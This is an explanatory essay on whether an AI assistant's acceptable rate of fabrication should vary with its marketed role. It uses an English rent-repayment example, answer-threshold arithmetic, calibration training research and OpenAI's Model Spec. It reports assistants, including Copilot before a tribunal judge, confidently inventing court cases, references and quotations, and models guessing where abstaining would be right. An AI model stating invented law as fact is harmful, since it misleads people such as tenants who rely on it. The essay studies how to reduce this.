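# Should an AI assistant's tolerance for fabrication depend on the role it is marketed for?

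## What counts as fabrication, and what an advertised role is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce similar text. They answer questions fluently on almost any subject, but they sometimes invent court cases, research papers and quotations. Companies sell the same model as a chat companion, as a research aid that links to sources, or as part of software for lawyers. The seller is often an operator, a business that builds a product on another company's model. The question is whether makers should hold all these products to one standard of accuracy or to a standard that depends on each product's purpose.

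### One question, three products

Suppose a tenant in England rents a room from a company, which rents the flat from its owner. The flat needed a licence for shared occupation but never had one, so the tenant can ask a tribunal for a rent repayment order, which makes a landlord who has committed certain housing offences pay back rent. The company has no money, so the tenant wants to pursue the owner, and asks an assistant whether an order can be made against a landlord's landlord and which case settles the point.

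Suppose three products share one model. The chat companion might answer yes and invent a Court of Appeal decision, with plausible surnames and a reference number. The research aid might answer no and link to *Rakusen v Jepsen*, a real 2023 decision. The legal tool might cite the same case, add that Parliament has since changed the rule, and ask when the offence took place. These answers are hypothetical, and real ones may not match the labels, since the companion could get the law right and the legal tool could invent the case.

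The correct answer depends on when the offence took place. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Rakusen v Jepsen and others* (2023), the justices held unanimously that a tribunal could make a rent repayment order only against the tenant's immediate landlord. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 then extended the orders to landlords higher up the chain, for offences from 1 May 2026. In an example from the housing charity Shelter's guide, *Rent repayment orders from 1 May 2026*, a flat lacked its licence from 23 March to 23 June 2026, so the tribunal must apply the old rules up to 30 April and the new ones afterwards.

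A judge has tried something close to this with real products. In a case before the First-tier Tribunal (2025), leaseholders in Poole had taken over the management of their building under a statutory "right to manage", and the freeholder still wanted them to pay for its insurance. The freeholder's side relied on a decision called *Qdime*, which had no bearing on the matter. Judge Gethin wondered why anyone would cite it, and typed the legal question into Microsoft's M365 Copilot. It described *Qdime* as a Court of Appeal judgment and gave the reference number of a case about care proceedings. When the judge added a question mark, the same product gave the real decision, which came from the Upper Tribunal. Microsoft Copilot on a desktop computer also gave the real reference at first, but later, in response to identical wording, it gave a different Court of Appeal reference that matched no judgment.

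In the replies the judge quoted, the landlord kept the right to insure. The real *Qdime* concerned an ordinary management company named in the leases and did not involve the right-to-manage statute. Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) and Upper Tribunal* (2026), a post by the housing solicitor Giles Peaker, called the responses inconsistent but "consistently clear, confident and wrong". A handful of queries by one judge is not enough to rank the two products, but it shows that a product carrying the name of Microsoft's office software could invent a court case, as the general chatbot did.

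### Fabrication and its neighbours

Fabrication is content that an assistant invents and presents as fact. Hallucination, the more common word, is broader. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which includes ordinary mistakes. Researchers who classify these failures usually separate mistakes from fabrications. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "factual inconsistency" for text that contradicts established knowledge and "factual fabrication" for text that looks factual but can't be verified with any known evidence. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy for training models to detect hallucinations, makes nearly the same distinction.

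Whether a claim can be verified is an awkward test for fabrication by itself. A true fact that nobody wrote down would fail it, while an invented court case is fairly easy to expose, because courts number their decisions and a search for a false number finds nothing or the wrong case. A fabrication is a problem for readers because it has no basis.

It need not be a whole invented case or paper. In an appeal about hotel rooms that Nearly Legal describes, a company director quoted paragraph 18 of a real judgment to show that a microwave counted as cooking facilities. The real paragraph 18 contains nothing of the kind, and the director accepted that the passage came from AI. The judgment existed; the quotation was a fabrication. *HAD* likewise includes a type of fabrication that introduces no new entity. (A real source attached to a claim that it does not support, with or without an invented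 quotation, makes a misgrounded citation, one of several kinds of false citation.)

An ordinary error starts from something real and gets it wrong, as when an assistant dates *Rakusen* to 2022. It can be hard to tell such an error from a fabrication. In the Poole case, the freeholder's side gave a false reference for *Gala Unity*, a genuine 2011 Upper Tribunal decision, and the First-tier Tribunal concluded that the reference was an AI hallucination. Nearly Legal reports that in a London case involving the same freeholder, another judge took *Gala Unity* itself for an authority that apparently did not exist. A model fabricates a number when it supplies one because a number usually appears in that place, but on the page the result looks the same as a person's copying error.

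Outdated information was once correct. An assistant that cites *Rakusen* and tells a tenant that the owner is safe from a claim over an offence in June 2026 is citing a real case for a rule that no longer applies. The tenant would lose money just the same if the case were invented, but then there would be no newer version to look up, while a more recent source can correct an outdated answer.

Fiction falls outside the definition because nobody presents it as fact. A user who asks for a courtroom drama wants an invented case, and *HAD* excludes artistic and creative fiction for that reason. This matters especially for chat companions because some people use them for role play. If a user stops the role play to ask about a real tenancy, an invented case in the reply is a fabrication, whatever character the companion was playing.

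### Confidence, hedges and abstention

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims and attaches "80% sure" to each. It is well calibrated at that level if about 80 are right, and overconfident if only 55 are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain this with a weather forecaster, whose 30% forecasts of rain should be followed by rain about 30% of the time. Good calibration does not make an assistant accurate, but it gives the user a fair idea of how often to expect errors. The well-calibrated assistant above still gets about 20 claims wrong, and some of those may be fabrications.

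Most assistants express confidence in words. A hedge is wording that marks a statement as uncertain, such as "I think" or "I could not confirm this". An assistant abstains when it declines to answer, typically by saying "I don't know". A tenant who reads "I think the case is *Rakusen*, but check whether the law has changed" has a hedged answer and can act on it. If the assistant instead says "I don't know which case settles this", the tenant has no lead to follow, true or false.

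Tolerance for fabrication is the rate of invented content that a maker or user will accept, or a rule will allow, in return for more answers. Figures published by OpenAI show this trade-off. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model scores slightly higher on the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly. But among the questions each model answered, the newer one was right about 46% of the time and the older one about 24%. Accepting the older model's error rate for the sake of two more correct answers per hundred questions shows a high tolerance for fabrication.

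### Why models invent details

Language models first learn to predict the next word, which teaches them what text usually looks like. But an isolated fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern they could learn, so they make errors about such facts. Later training reduces these errors, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy alone. Under that scoring, "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

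Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the first point for a simplified setting. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has had only next-word training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the text contains no errors. Finished products still give made-up answers. In November 2025 the researchers asked three assistants, without web search, what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered wrongly instead of abstaining. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was an investment fund, and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

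The researchers acknowledge that this account explains invented references less well. Authors and publishers mention a paper in many places, so references should not be especially rare in the training text, but models have often invented them. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. If so, an assistant that looks up references has an advantage over one that recalls them, whichever role its maker advertises.

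### What could change with the role

The rent question shows three separate things that a maker could set differently for a companion, a research aid and a legal tool. The first is how likely the assistant must be to have the right case before it names one, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The second is how it words its confidence, since it can express the same 70% belief as a flat statement, as "probably", or as a number. The third is what proof it needs. A legal tool could refuse to name any case unless it has fetched the judgment and found the passage that supports the claim, while a companion could name a case from memory and leave the tenant to check it.

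These settings can be changed independently. A companion might chat without hedging and still decline to answer whenever it lacks a source. A research aid might link to a document for every sentence but answer too readily, attaching references to weak guesses. Someone who wants "higher standards" for legal tools may want only one of these settings changed.

### What a product is for

An advertised role is the purpose a company states in a product's name, promotion and sales material. For example, Meta launched its model Galactica in 2022 as a tool for scientists. A product's terms of use and the way people use it also indicate what it is for, and these can differ widely from the advertised role and from each other.

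Copilot is a good example. In the consumer terms that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) welcomed users to "your personal AI companion" and, further down, told them that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that they should not rely on it for important advice. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* set that clause against years of marketing, while pointing out that businesses have different terms. The consumer document excludes Microsoft 365 Copilot apps unless the app itself brings the terms in. So of the two products that gave Judge Gethin an invented Court of Appeal reference, the entertainment clause would ordinarily reach only one. (This version of the terms took effect the day after the decision, though the clause itself is older.)

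ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's beginnings in the Bing search engine. The spokesperson said the phrase no longer reflected how people use the product and promised to change it.

People take legal problems to AI. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a south London man who used a model to draft his challenge to a rent rise of £17.92 a month. The tribunal instead cut his rent by about $279 a month. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* reports a surge of long and often meritless challenges that mix real grievances with hallucinated law. Anyone setting a standard based on the advertised role would have to decide how to treat users like these when the product they chose was sold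 for conversation.

### The possible answers

The simplest answer to the title question is no. An invented court case is just as false in a companion app as in a legal tool, and makers should hold every product to the same low rate of fabrication. Assistants will then decline to answer more often, even when people wanted only a quick guess or a relaxed conversation.

The opposite answer is that the standard should depend on the advertised role. A legal tool would name a case only when nearly certain, while a companion could guess more freely. Much would then depend on whether buyers understand the advertised role and act on it. A compromise bars every assistant from inventing sources, for example, and adds duties for products sold for serious work, such as checking that a cited case is still good law.

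Others would tie the standard to the question asked. The tenant stands to lose the same rent whichever assistant they use, so every assistant should take equal care over the rent question and could be looser about trivia. Kalai and colleagues similarly observe that an invented acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for an elevator, though they also note that different harms are hard to assess. The user could also set the standard by stating how sure the assistant must be before it answers, but few people do that unprompted.

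The advertised role could instead depend on the fabrication rate. A company would be allowed to market a model as a legal tool only after showing that the model rarely invents law. Until then, it would have to market the model as something else.

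## How the cost of an error sets the point at which to answer

How sure an assistant should be before it names a case for the tenant depends on how much harm a wrong case would do compared with the good a right one would do. A short calculation turns that comparison into a minimum probability.

### The answer threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. L is the error penalty, the cost of a wrong answer in units of the value of a right one. When L is 3, one invented case undoes the good of three real ones. If the assistant's best guess has probability p of being right, it has probability 1 − p of being wrong, so answering scores on average

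p − L(1 − p).

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is better when this average is above 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and dividing by 1 + L gives

p > L/(1 + L).

The fraction on the right is the answer threshold, t. When errors carry no penalty, t is 0 and the assistant should always guess. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. The penalty can also be calculated from the threshold, as L = t/(1 − t). A company that wants its legal tool to name a case only when it is at least 95% sure is implicitly treating a wrong case as 19 times as bad as a right case is good.

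The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition machine that may decline to classify some items. The machine should accept its most probable reading if the probability reaches a set threshold, and otherwise reject the item. An earlier paper by Chow gave a character-reading system a "rejection channel" beside the channels for the characters, and weighted the system's decisions by their consequences. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) point out in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that rejected items typically go on to a more careful process, such as classification by hand.

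Kalai and colleagues, who credit Chow with the rule, applied it to language models. They mostly use a version in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, because they find it easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. This leads to the same decisions as the version that gives 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3.

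Kalai and colleagues' contrast between an invented acronym and a false elevator capacity shows why a single penalty doesn't suit every question. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure of its answer to both questions, and that L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1 for the acronym and 9 for the elevator. (The researchers give no figures.) Answering scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, on the acronym question and 0.7 − 2.7, or −2, on the elevator question. The assistant should answer the first and decline the second, although it is equally sure of both answers. The researchers make the same criticism of the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts one point for every wrong answer. That penalty sets the threshold for answering at 50% on every question. They consider this better than no penalty but not suitable everywhere.

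In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) link the penalty to the kind of work. They suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which would put the thresholds at 0.5 and 0.99. These numbers are examples rather than measurements, but they are close to what people have in mind when they say a serious tool should meet a higher standard.

### One model at several thresholds

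A hypothetical model faces 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answers to 60 of them, 70% sure of 25 and 30% sure of 15. It is perfectly calibrated, so if it answered everything, it would on average get 57 of the first group right, 17.5 of the second and 4.5 of the third. The penalty for a wrong answer determines which groups it should answer.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Right | Wrong | Abstentions |
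|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 74.5 | 10.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 57 | 3 | 40 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 57 | 3 | 40 |

The last two rows match only because no question in this set falls between 75% and 90%. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 means giving up 17.5 right answers to avoid 7.5 wrong ones. That trade makes sense for someone who will present the answer to a judge, but not for someone settling an argument about a film. With a penalty of 9, answering all 100 questions scores 79 − 189, or −110, while answering only the 60 safest scores 57 − 27, or 30. With a penalty of 1, answering those 60 scores 54, while answering 85 scores 64.

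The expected number of wrong answers falls from 21 to 3 across the table because the threshold changes, while the model's knowledge and its confidence in each answer stay the same. So a company could sell this model as both a companion and a legal tool, with a different tolerance for fabrication in each, and still require it to be equally well calibrated in both. A companion with a low threshold will guess more often, but it need not express 95% confidence in guesses that are right 30% of the time.

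Kalai and colleagues score only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and say they left out hedged answers for simplicity. A hedged wrong answer might do less damage than a flat one because the user is more likely to check it. L would then be lower for hedged answers, and an assistant could reasonably offer a hedged guess when its confidence is too low for a flat statement.

### Penalties for single questions and for refusals

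The advertised role is only a rough guide to L. A companion app that mostly answers trivia questions will sometimes get the elevator question, and a lawyer may ask a legal tool what an acronym means. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore give each question its own penalty. They showed language models four questions at a time, asked which failure would have the worst consequences and which the mildest, and used the choices to calculate a penalty for each of 15,000 questions. Twenty-five people did the same task for 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the models' ranking, where 1 would be complete agreement. So people and models largely agree about which errors are worse, though a ranking can't establish that one error is nine times as bad as another.

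Under these penalties, a model can answer more questions correctly and still be less useful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%. But Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Sol did better in subjects where the penalty for mistakes was small and lost more where it was large. It also tried to answer far more of the questions it should have refused, such as those with a false premise or missing information. Such questions made up half of the test but are probably rarer in ordinary use, so the gap between the two models might be smaller there.

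If models could judge the stakes of each question, companies would have less need to set a penalty by role. Lei and colleagues asked four models to assess the risk of each question before answering. The results were inconsistent, and three of the four did better with a plain reminder that they could refuse. A penalty set by role is less precise than one set for each question, but companies can at least choose it in advance.

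The simple rule also treats an abstention as free. If a needless refusal costs the user C, because they must pay for help or go without, then answering is better whenever p − L(1 − p) is above −C, and the threshold becomes

(L − C)/(1 + L).

Lei and colleagues use this formula and mostly set C at 2. With an error penalty of 9, that lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. The 25 questions in the middle group of the worked example, which the model should have declined, now break even. The choice of C can also affect product comparisons. The ranking of the models in *UtilityBench* was fairly stable for C between 0.5 and 4 and began to change noticeably at 8.

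Refusals probably harm a tenant more than they harm a lawyer. A lawyer whose research tool gives no answer can open a legal database or ask a colleague, while a tenant with a hearing next week may have nowhere else to go. This is a reason for a product aimed at the public to answer more readily, and it doesn't assume that the public deserves less accurate answers.

### When users check the answers

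The penalty also depends on what the user does next. An invented case does little harm if the reader looks it up, finds nothing and discards it. If an error that the user catches does no harm, then L is the harm from an undetected error multiplied by the share of errors that the user misses.

To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose an undetected error in legal work does 9 units of harm, and a lawyer catches 90% of errors. The effective penalty is 9 × 0.1, or 0.9, and the confidence threshold for answering is about 0.47. Suppose an undetected error does only 3 units of harm to a casual user of a companion, but the user catches just 10% of errors. The penalty is then 3 × 0.9, or 2.7, and the threshold is about 0.73. With these figures, the companion should be surer than the legal tool before it answers, the opposite of what most people would expect from the labels.

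The reversal depends on how well the lawyer checks. If the lawyer catches 70% of errors instead of 90%, the effective penalty rises to 2.7 and the two products need the same threshold. At 50%, the legal tool's threshold is about 0.82. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they cite, but that doesn't guarantee any catch rate. Advertising the product as reliable for legal work may itself lead lawyers to check its answers less carefully, which would raise the threshold it needs.

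Checking also takes time, which the illustration leaves out. Mohamadi and colleagues let their penalty include verification time, which they put at anything from milliseconds for trivia to hours for a formal proof. Users have to check right answers as well as wrong ones, because they don't know in advance which is which. If checking reduces the value of every answer by k, the threshold becomes (L + k)/(1 + L). The lawyer's threshold reaches the casual user's 0.73 once k is about 0.49, so the reversal disappears if checking uses up roughly half the value of a right answer. Looking up a case reference in a minute should use up much less than that, but confirming that a long judgment supports an argument could easily use up more.

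Counting the harm of a refusal can again change which product needs the higher threshold. If the casual user loses 1 point whenever the companion declines a question it could have answered, and the lawyer loses nothing, the companion's threshold falls from 0.73 to about 0.46, almost the same as the lawyer's original 0.47. A maker can't tell which product should be more cautious just from knowing that one is for lawyers and the other is for conversation. It would also need to know how often users check answers, how burdensome checking is, and where else they can turn.

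### What overconfidence does to the rule

All these thresholds assume the assistant is well calibrated. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) trains and tests models with an equivalent score. It notes that the rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its true chance of success.

Suppose L is 9 and a model is just over 90% confident on questions it gets right 70% of the time. It answers because its confidence is over the threshold, and it scores an average of 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2.0 per question, when abstaining would have scored 0. In the set of 100 questions, a model that made this mistake on the middle group would answer 85 questions instead of 60, and its total would fall from 30 to −20.

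Mistaking a 70% chance of being right for 90% is harmless at a penalty of 1, because the threshold is then 0.5 and the model should answer either way. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the general point using Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8. Once the probability is known to be above 0.8, learning whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't help. Overconfidence leads to a bad decision only when it moves the estimate across the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives the resulting loss as (1 + L) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold, where L is the penalty. For the earlier example, this formula also gives 2.0 (10 × 0.2).

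Poor calibration is therefore more dangerous in products with high penalties. This is a reason to test a legal tool's calibration more strictly, especially on answers where the model is nearly certain. A companion needs good calibration too, because its users also rely on its stated confidence when they decide what to check. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

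A maker who knows where a model is overconfident can compensate. Fumera and colleagues show that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only when the probabilities are exactly right, and they propose a separate threshold for each class of item. They raise the threshold for classes whose probabilities the system overestimates and lower it for those it underestimates. They tested this on aerial and radar-type sensor data from farmland near Feltwell, England, with five classes such as potatoes and carrots. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at every rejection rate they plotted, up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more settings to adjust. The approach still carries over to an assistant. If a model is overconfident about case references but well calibrated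 about statutes, its maker could require more confidence before it cites a case.

### Training a model to state its real chances

A model whose confidence is accurate from the start would be better. Many recent models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident the model was.

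Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented the method at a machine-learning conference in April 2026 and call it RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

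c − (q − c)².

The squared part is the Brier score, which forecasters use to compare stated probabilities with what happened. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with 90% confidence but only −0.01 with 10% confidence, so the model loses little for an error when it has stated low confidence.

The model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The second term is a penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time averages a reward of 0.49 per answer if it states 70%, and 0.45 if it states 90%. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

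Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could score perfectly by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Damani and colleagues also show that some other measures of confidence would bring this problem back. The logarithmic score, for example, can subtract an unlimited amount. If it replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. A bounded measure such as the Brier score avoids this.

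The researchers tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters. One set of questions, HotpotQA, requires the model to combine facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.37, or 37 percentage points, after ordinary training and 0.03 with RLCR. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with RLCR. On mathematics problems, calibration error was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.10 with RLCR, while accuracy was 72.9% and 72.7%.

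Most of the improvement came from the new reward. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. They also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. Its error was 0.07, but this approach requires running two models.

MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026) reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. That matches the HotpotQA result, where the test questions resembled the training questions. On six other question sets, the model trained on HotpotQA had an average error of 0.21, against 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before either. The error roughly halved, but a typical gap of 21 points is far too large for a product that should answer only above 90%. Users of a general assistant regularly ask it unfamiliar questions, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge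 that the error on such questions is often high, and that the model may still give high confidence to several answers that contradict one another.

Calibration alone also does not prevent fabrication. Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model invents every answer, attaches 0% confidence to each and has no calibration error. They think it may be better in many applications to withhold such answers, particularly from users who ignore low-confidence warnings. A product built on an RLCR-trained model would still need a confidence threshold. Its operator could set one for each role and use ordinary software to block any answer whose stated confidence falls below it.

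Mohamadi and colleagues instead train the threshold into the model. They give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error, and they train a separate model for each penalty. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with no penalty got 11.4% wrong and almost never abstained. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers to 6.25%, while right answers fell by only about one percentage point, to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and got only about 63% right. If a wrong answer does only as much harm as a right one does good, the model trained with a penalty of 10 scores about 60 per 100 problems and the one trained with a penalty of 1 scores about 81, so too much caution would make a homework helper less useful. On logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 produced a model that abstained on everything.

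When errors carried a penalty, these specialised models did better than a model trained in the style of RLCR with a threshold on its stated confidence. But a company would need a separate version for each penalty, since a single model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained to use the penalty given in its instructions responded only weakly to it. A threshold outside the model is easier to change, but it depends on accurate confidence figures. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adjusted small open models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and then applied a 75% threshold to another set. This worked less well than telling the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

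## How assistants are told their role, and whether they adjust

A language model does not receive the advertisement for the product it runs in. A company that wants the same model to guess freely as a companion and hold back as a legal tool has to convey that in some other way.

### From the product to the model

Training gives a model its habits, including how readily it guesses. Developers also publish rules for the behaviour they want and train their models to follow them. An operator then adds standing instructions before the user asks a question. In the rent example, much of the difference between the companion and the legal tool might come from a paragraph of these instructions, in which one operator asks for warmth and short replies and the other asks for case law.

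The October 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority in a "chain of command" (OpenAI, 2025). Fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI's own messages, then the operator's and then the user's. Instructions in a judgment or web page that the model fetches have no authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI wants models to follow this chain even when some people might disagree with the result.

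Users may not know that the operator has given the model any instructions, and OpenAI notes that a model running in another company's application cannot tell whether there is a user distinct from the operator. If the operator marks its instructions as confidential, the model should not reveal them, so a tenant might not be able to find out that the operator told the companion to guess. Models are not allowed to lie to protect instructions that nobody has marked as confidential.

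### What the published rules require

Under the October 2025 rules, models had to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. They had to consider how unsure they were and how much harm a wrong answer could cause, and be more cautious when the stakes were high. The standard therefore depends on the question, so the companion should express as much doubt about an uncertain case as the legal tool should.

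In one of OpenAI's examples of the rule, a model that is unsure how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age may answer "over 100" or "100-150", but "127" breaks the rule. In another, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin", which is a string of characters that a program calculates from the word. A model that has not memorised the hash should admit that it is unsure and recommend a tool. Giving a wrong hash introduced with "I believe" breaks the rule, and giving it without those words is a worse violation.

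The rules also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom have worked at OpenAI, call the ranking in the December 2025 version vague. That ranking puts a right answer first, then no answer, then a wrong answer, but gives no numbers.

A ranking without numbers is compatible with very different tolerances for fabrication. Suppose a flat right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.8 and an abstention 0. In a legal tool, a hedged error costs 1 and a flat error costs 3. If p is the chance of being right, a hedged answer is better than abstaining when

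0.8p − (1 − p) > 0,

which means p must be above about 0.56. A flat answer is better than a hedged one when

p − 3(1 − p) > 0.8p − (1 − p),

or when p is above about 0.91. Now suppose that in a companion a hedged error costs 0.25 and a flat error costs 1. The two cut-offs fall to about 0.24 and 0.79. A model that is 50% sure of a case would then abstain in the legal tool and offer the case with an "I think" in the companion. At 85% it would hedge in the legal tool and answer flatly in the companion. Both products would be following OpenAI's ranking.

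### What an operator may change

The rule on uncertainty was a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule in the Model Spec, which a model may set aside because of context alone. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, an operator who asks for a breezy companion or one-sentence replies might get fewer hedges without mentioning them.

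The rule against lying was stronger, because only an explicit instruction could override it. Operators could give one. In one example, an operator tells a bot named Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI counts "I'm not sure" as the compliant reply, but warns that misleading people this way may break its usage policies. A user can also ask for invented government statistics for a satirical article, since nobody expects them to be true.

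It is unclear which of these rules covers an invented court case. OpenAI describes an outright lie as an "intentionally untrue" statement, and a model's guess at a case name may not be one. But the rule against lying also required models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, and a guess stated as fact does not meet that requirement. If only the rule on uncertainty applies, describing the product's role could be enough to loosen the standard, but if the rule against lying also applies, the operator would have to explicitly ask the model to bluff.

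OpenAI held its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, to a stricter policy, under which customisation should never override a rule above the guideline level. This protects the rule against lying, but customisation can still change the rule on uncertainty. OpenAI encouraged other companies to adopt the policy but did not require it.

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency, one of the five values, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another value, care, includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. Including professional norms makes the assistant's role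 matter to some extent, since a lawyer who cites a case without reading it breaks such a norm and a friend who misremembers a film does not.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Models still treat guidelines as weak defaults that context can override. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. An approach based on character presumably leaves more to the model's judgment when someone using an AI companion suddenly asks about a tenancy.

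Published rules describe intended behaviour. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that OpenAI admits its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Alan Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the document a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it.

### Telling models the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models adjust when told how heavily mistakes are penalised. They used "open rubrics", test questions that include the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. In February 2026 they gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, including one about the years in which the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The researchers used default settings and did not equalise costs,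 so the results are a poor guide to which model is best.

The researchers first asked each question on its own, then added a scoring rule that gave credit for abstaining, with a threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 (an error penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9). Stating the rule as a penalty for errors gave similar results in a smaller trial.

They also tried a simple consistency check. The model answers the question twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they do and "I don't know" if they don't. With a threshold of 0, where abstaining is pointless, the model picks the better of the two answers. The table gives the average score per question with a penalty of 1. Always abstaining would score 0.

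| Model | Plain question | Penalty stated | Plain question, with check | Penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model, though Grok gained 0.20 per question, the most of any model, and Gemini gained only 0.03. The check worked at least as well as stating the penalty for three of the models and almost as well for Grok, even when the researchers never mentioned a penalty. An operator can build such a check into its software rather than rely on the model to weigh the stakes, but each answer then takes three steps instead of one.

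The plain-question scores also show how often each model guessed. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Gemini got 71% right and scored 0.43, so it got about 28% wrong and almost never abstained. GPT-5 got about 44% wrong and Grok about 47%. Claude got only 37% right, but it abstained on about a third of the questions and got about 30% wrong. The four models differed in their tolerance for fabrication without being told anything about a role.

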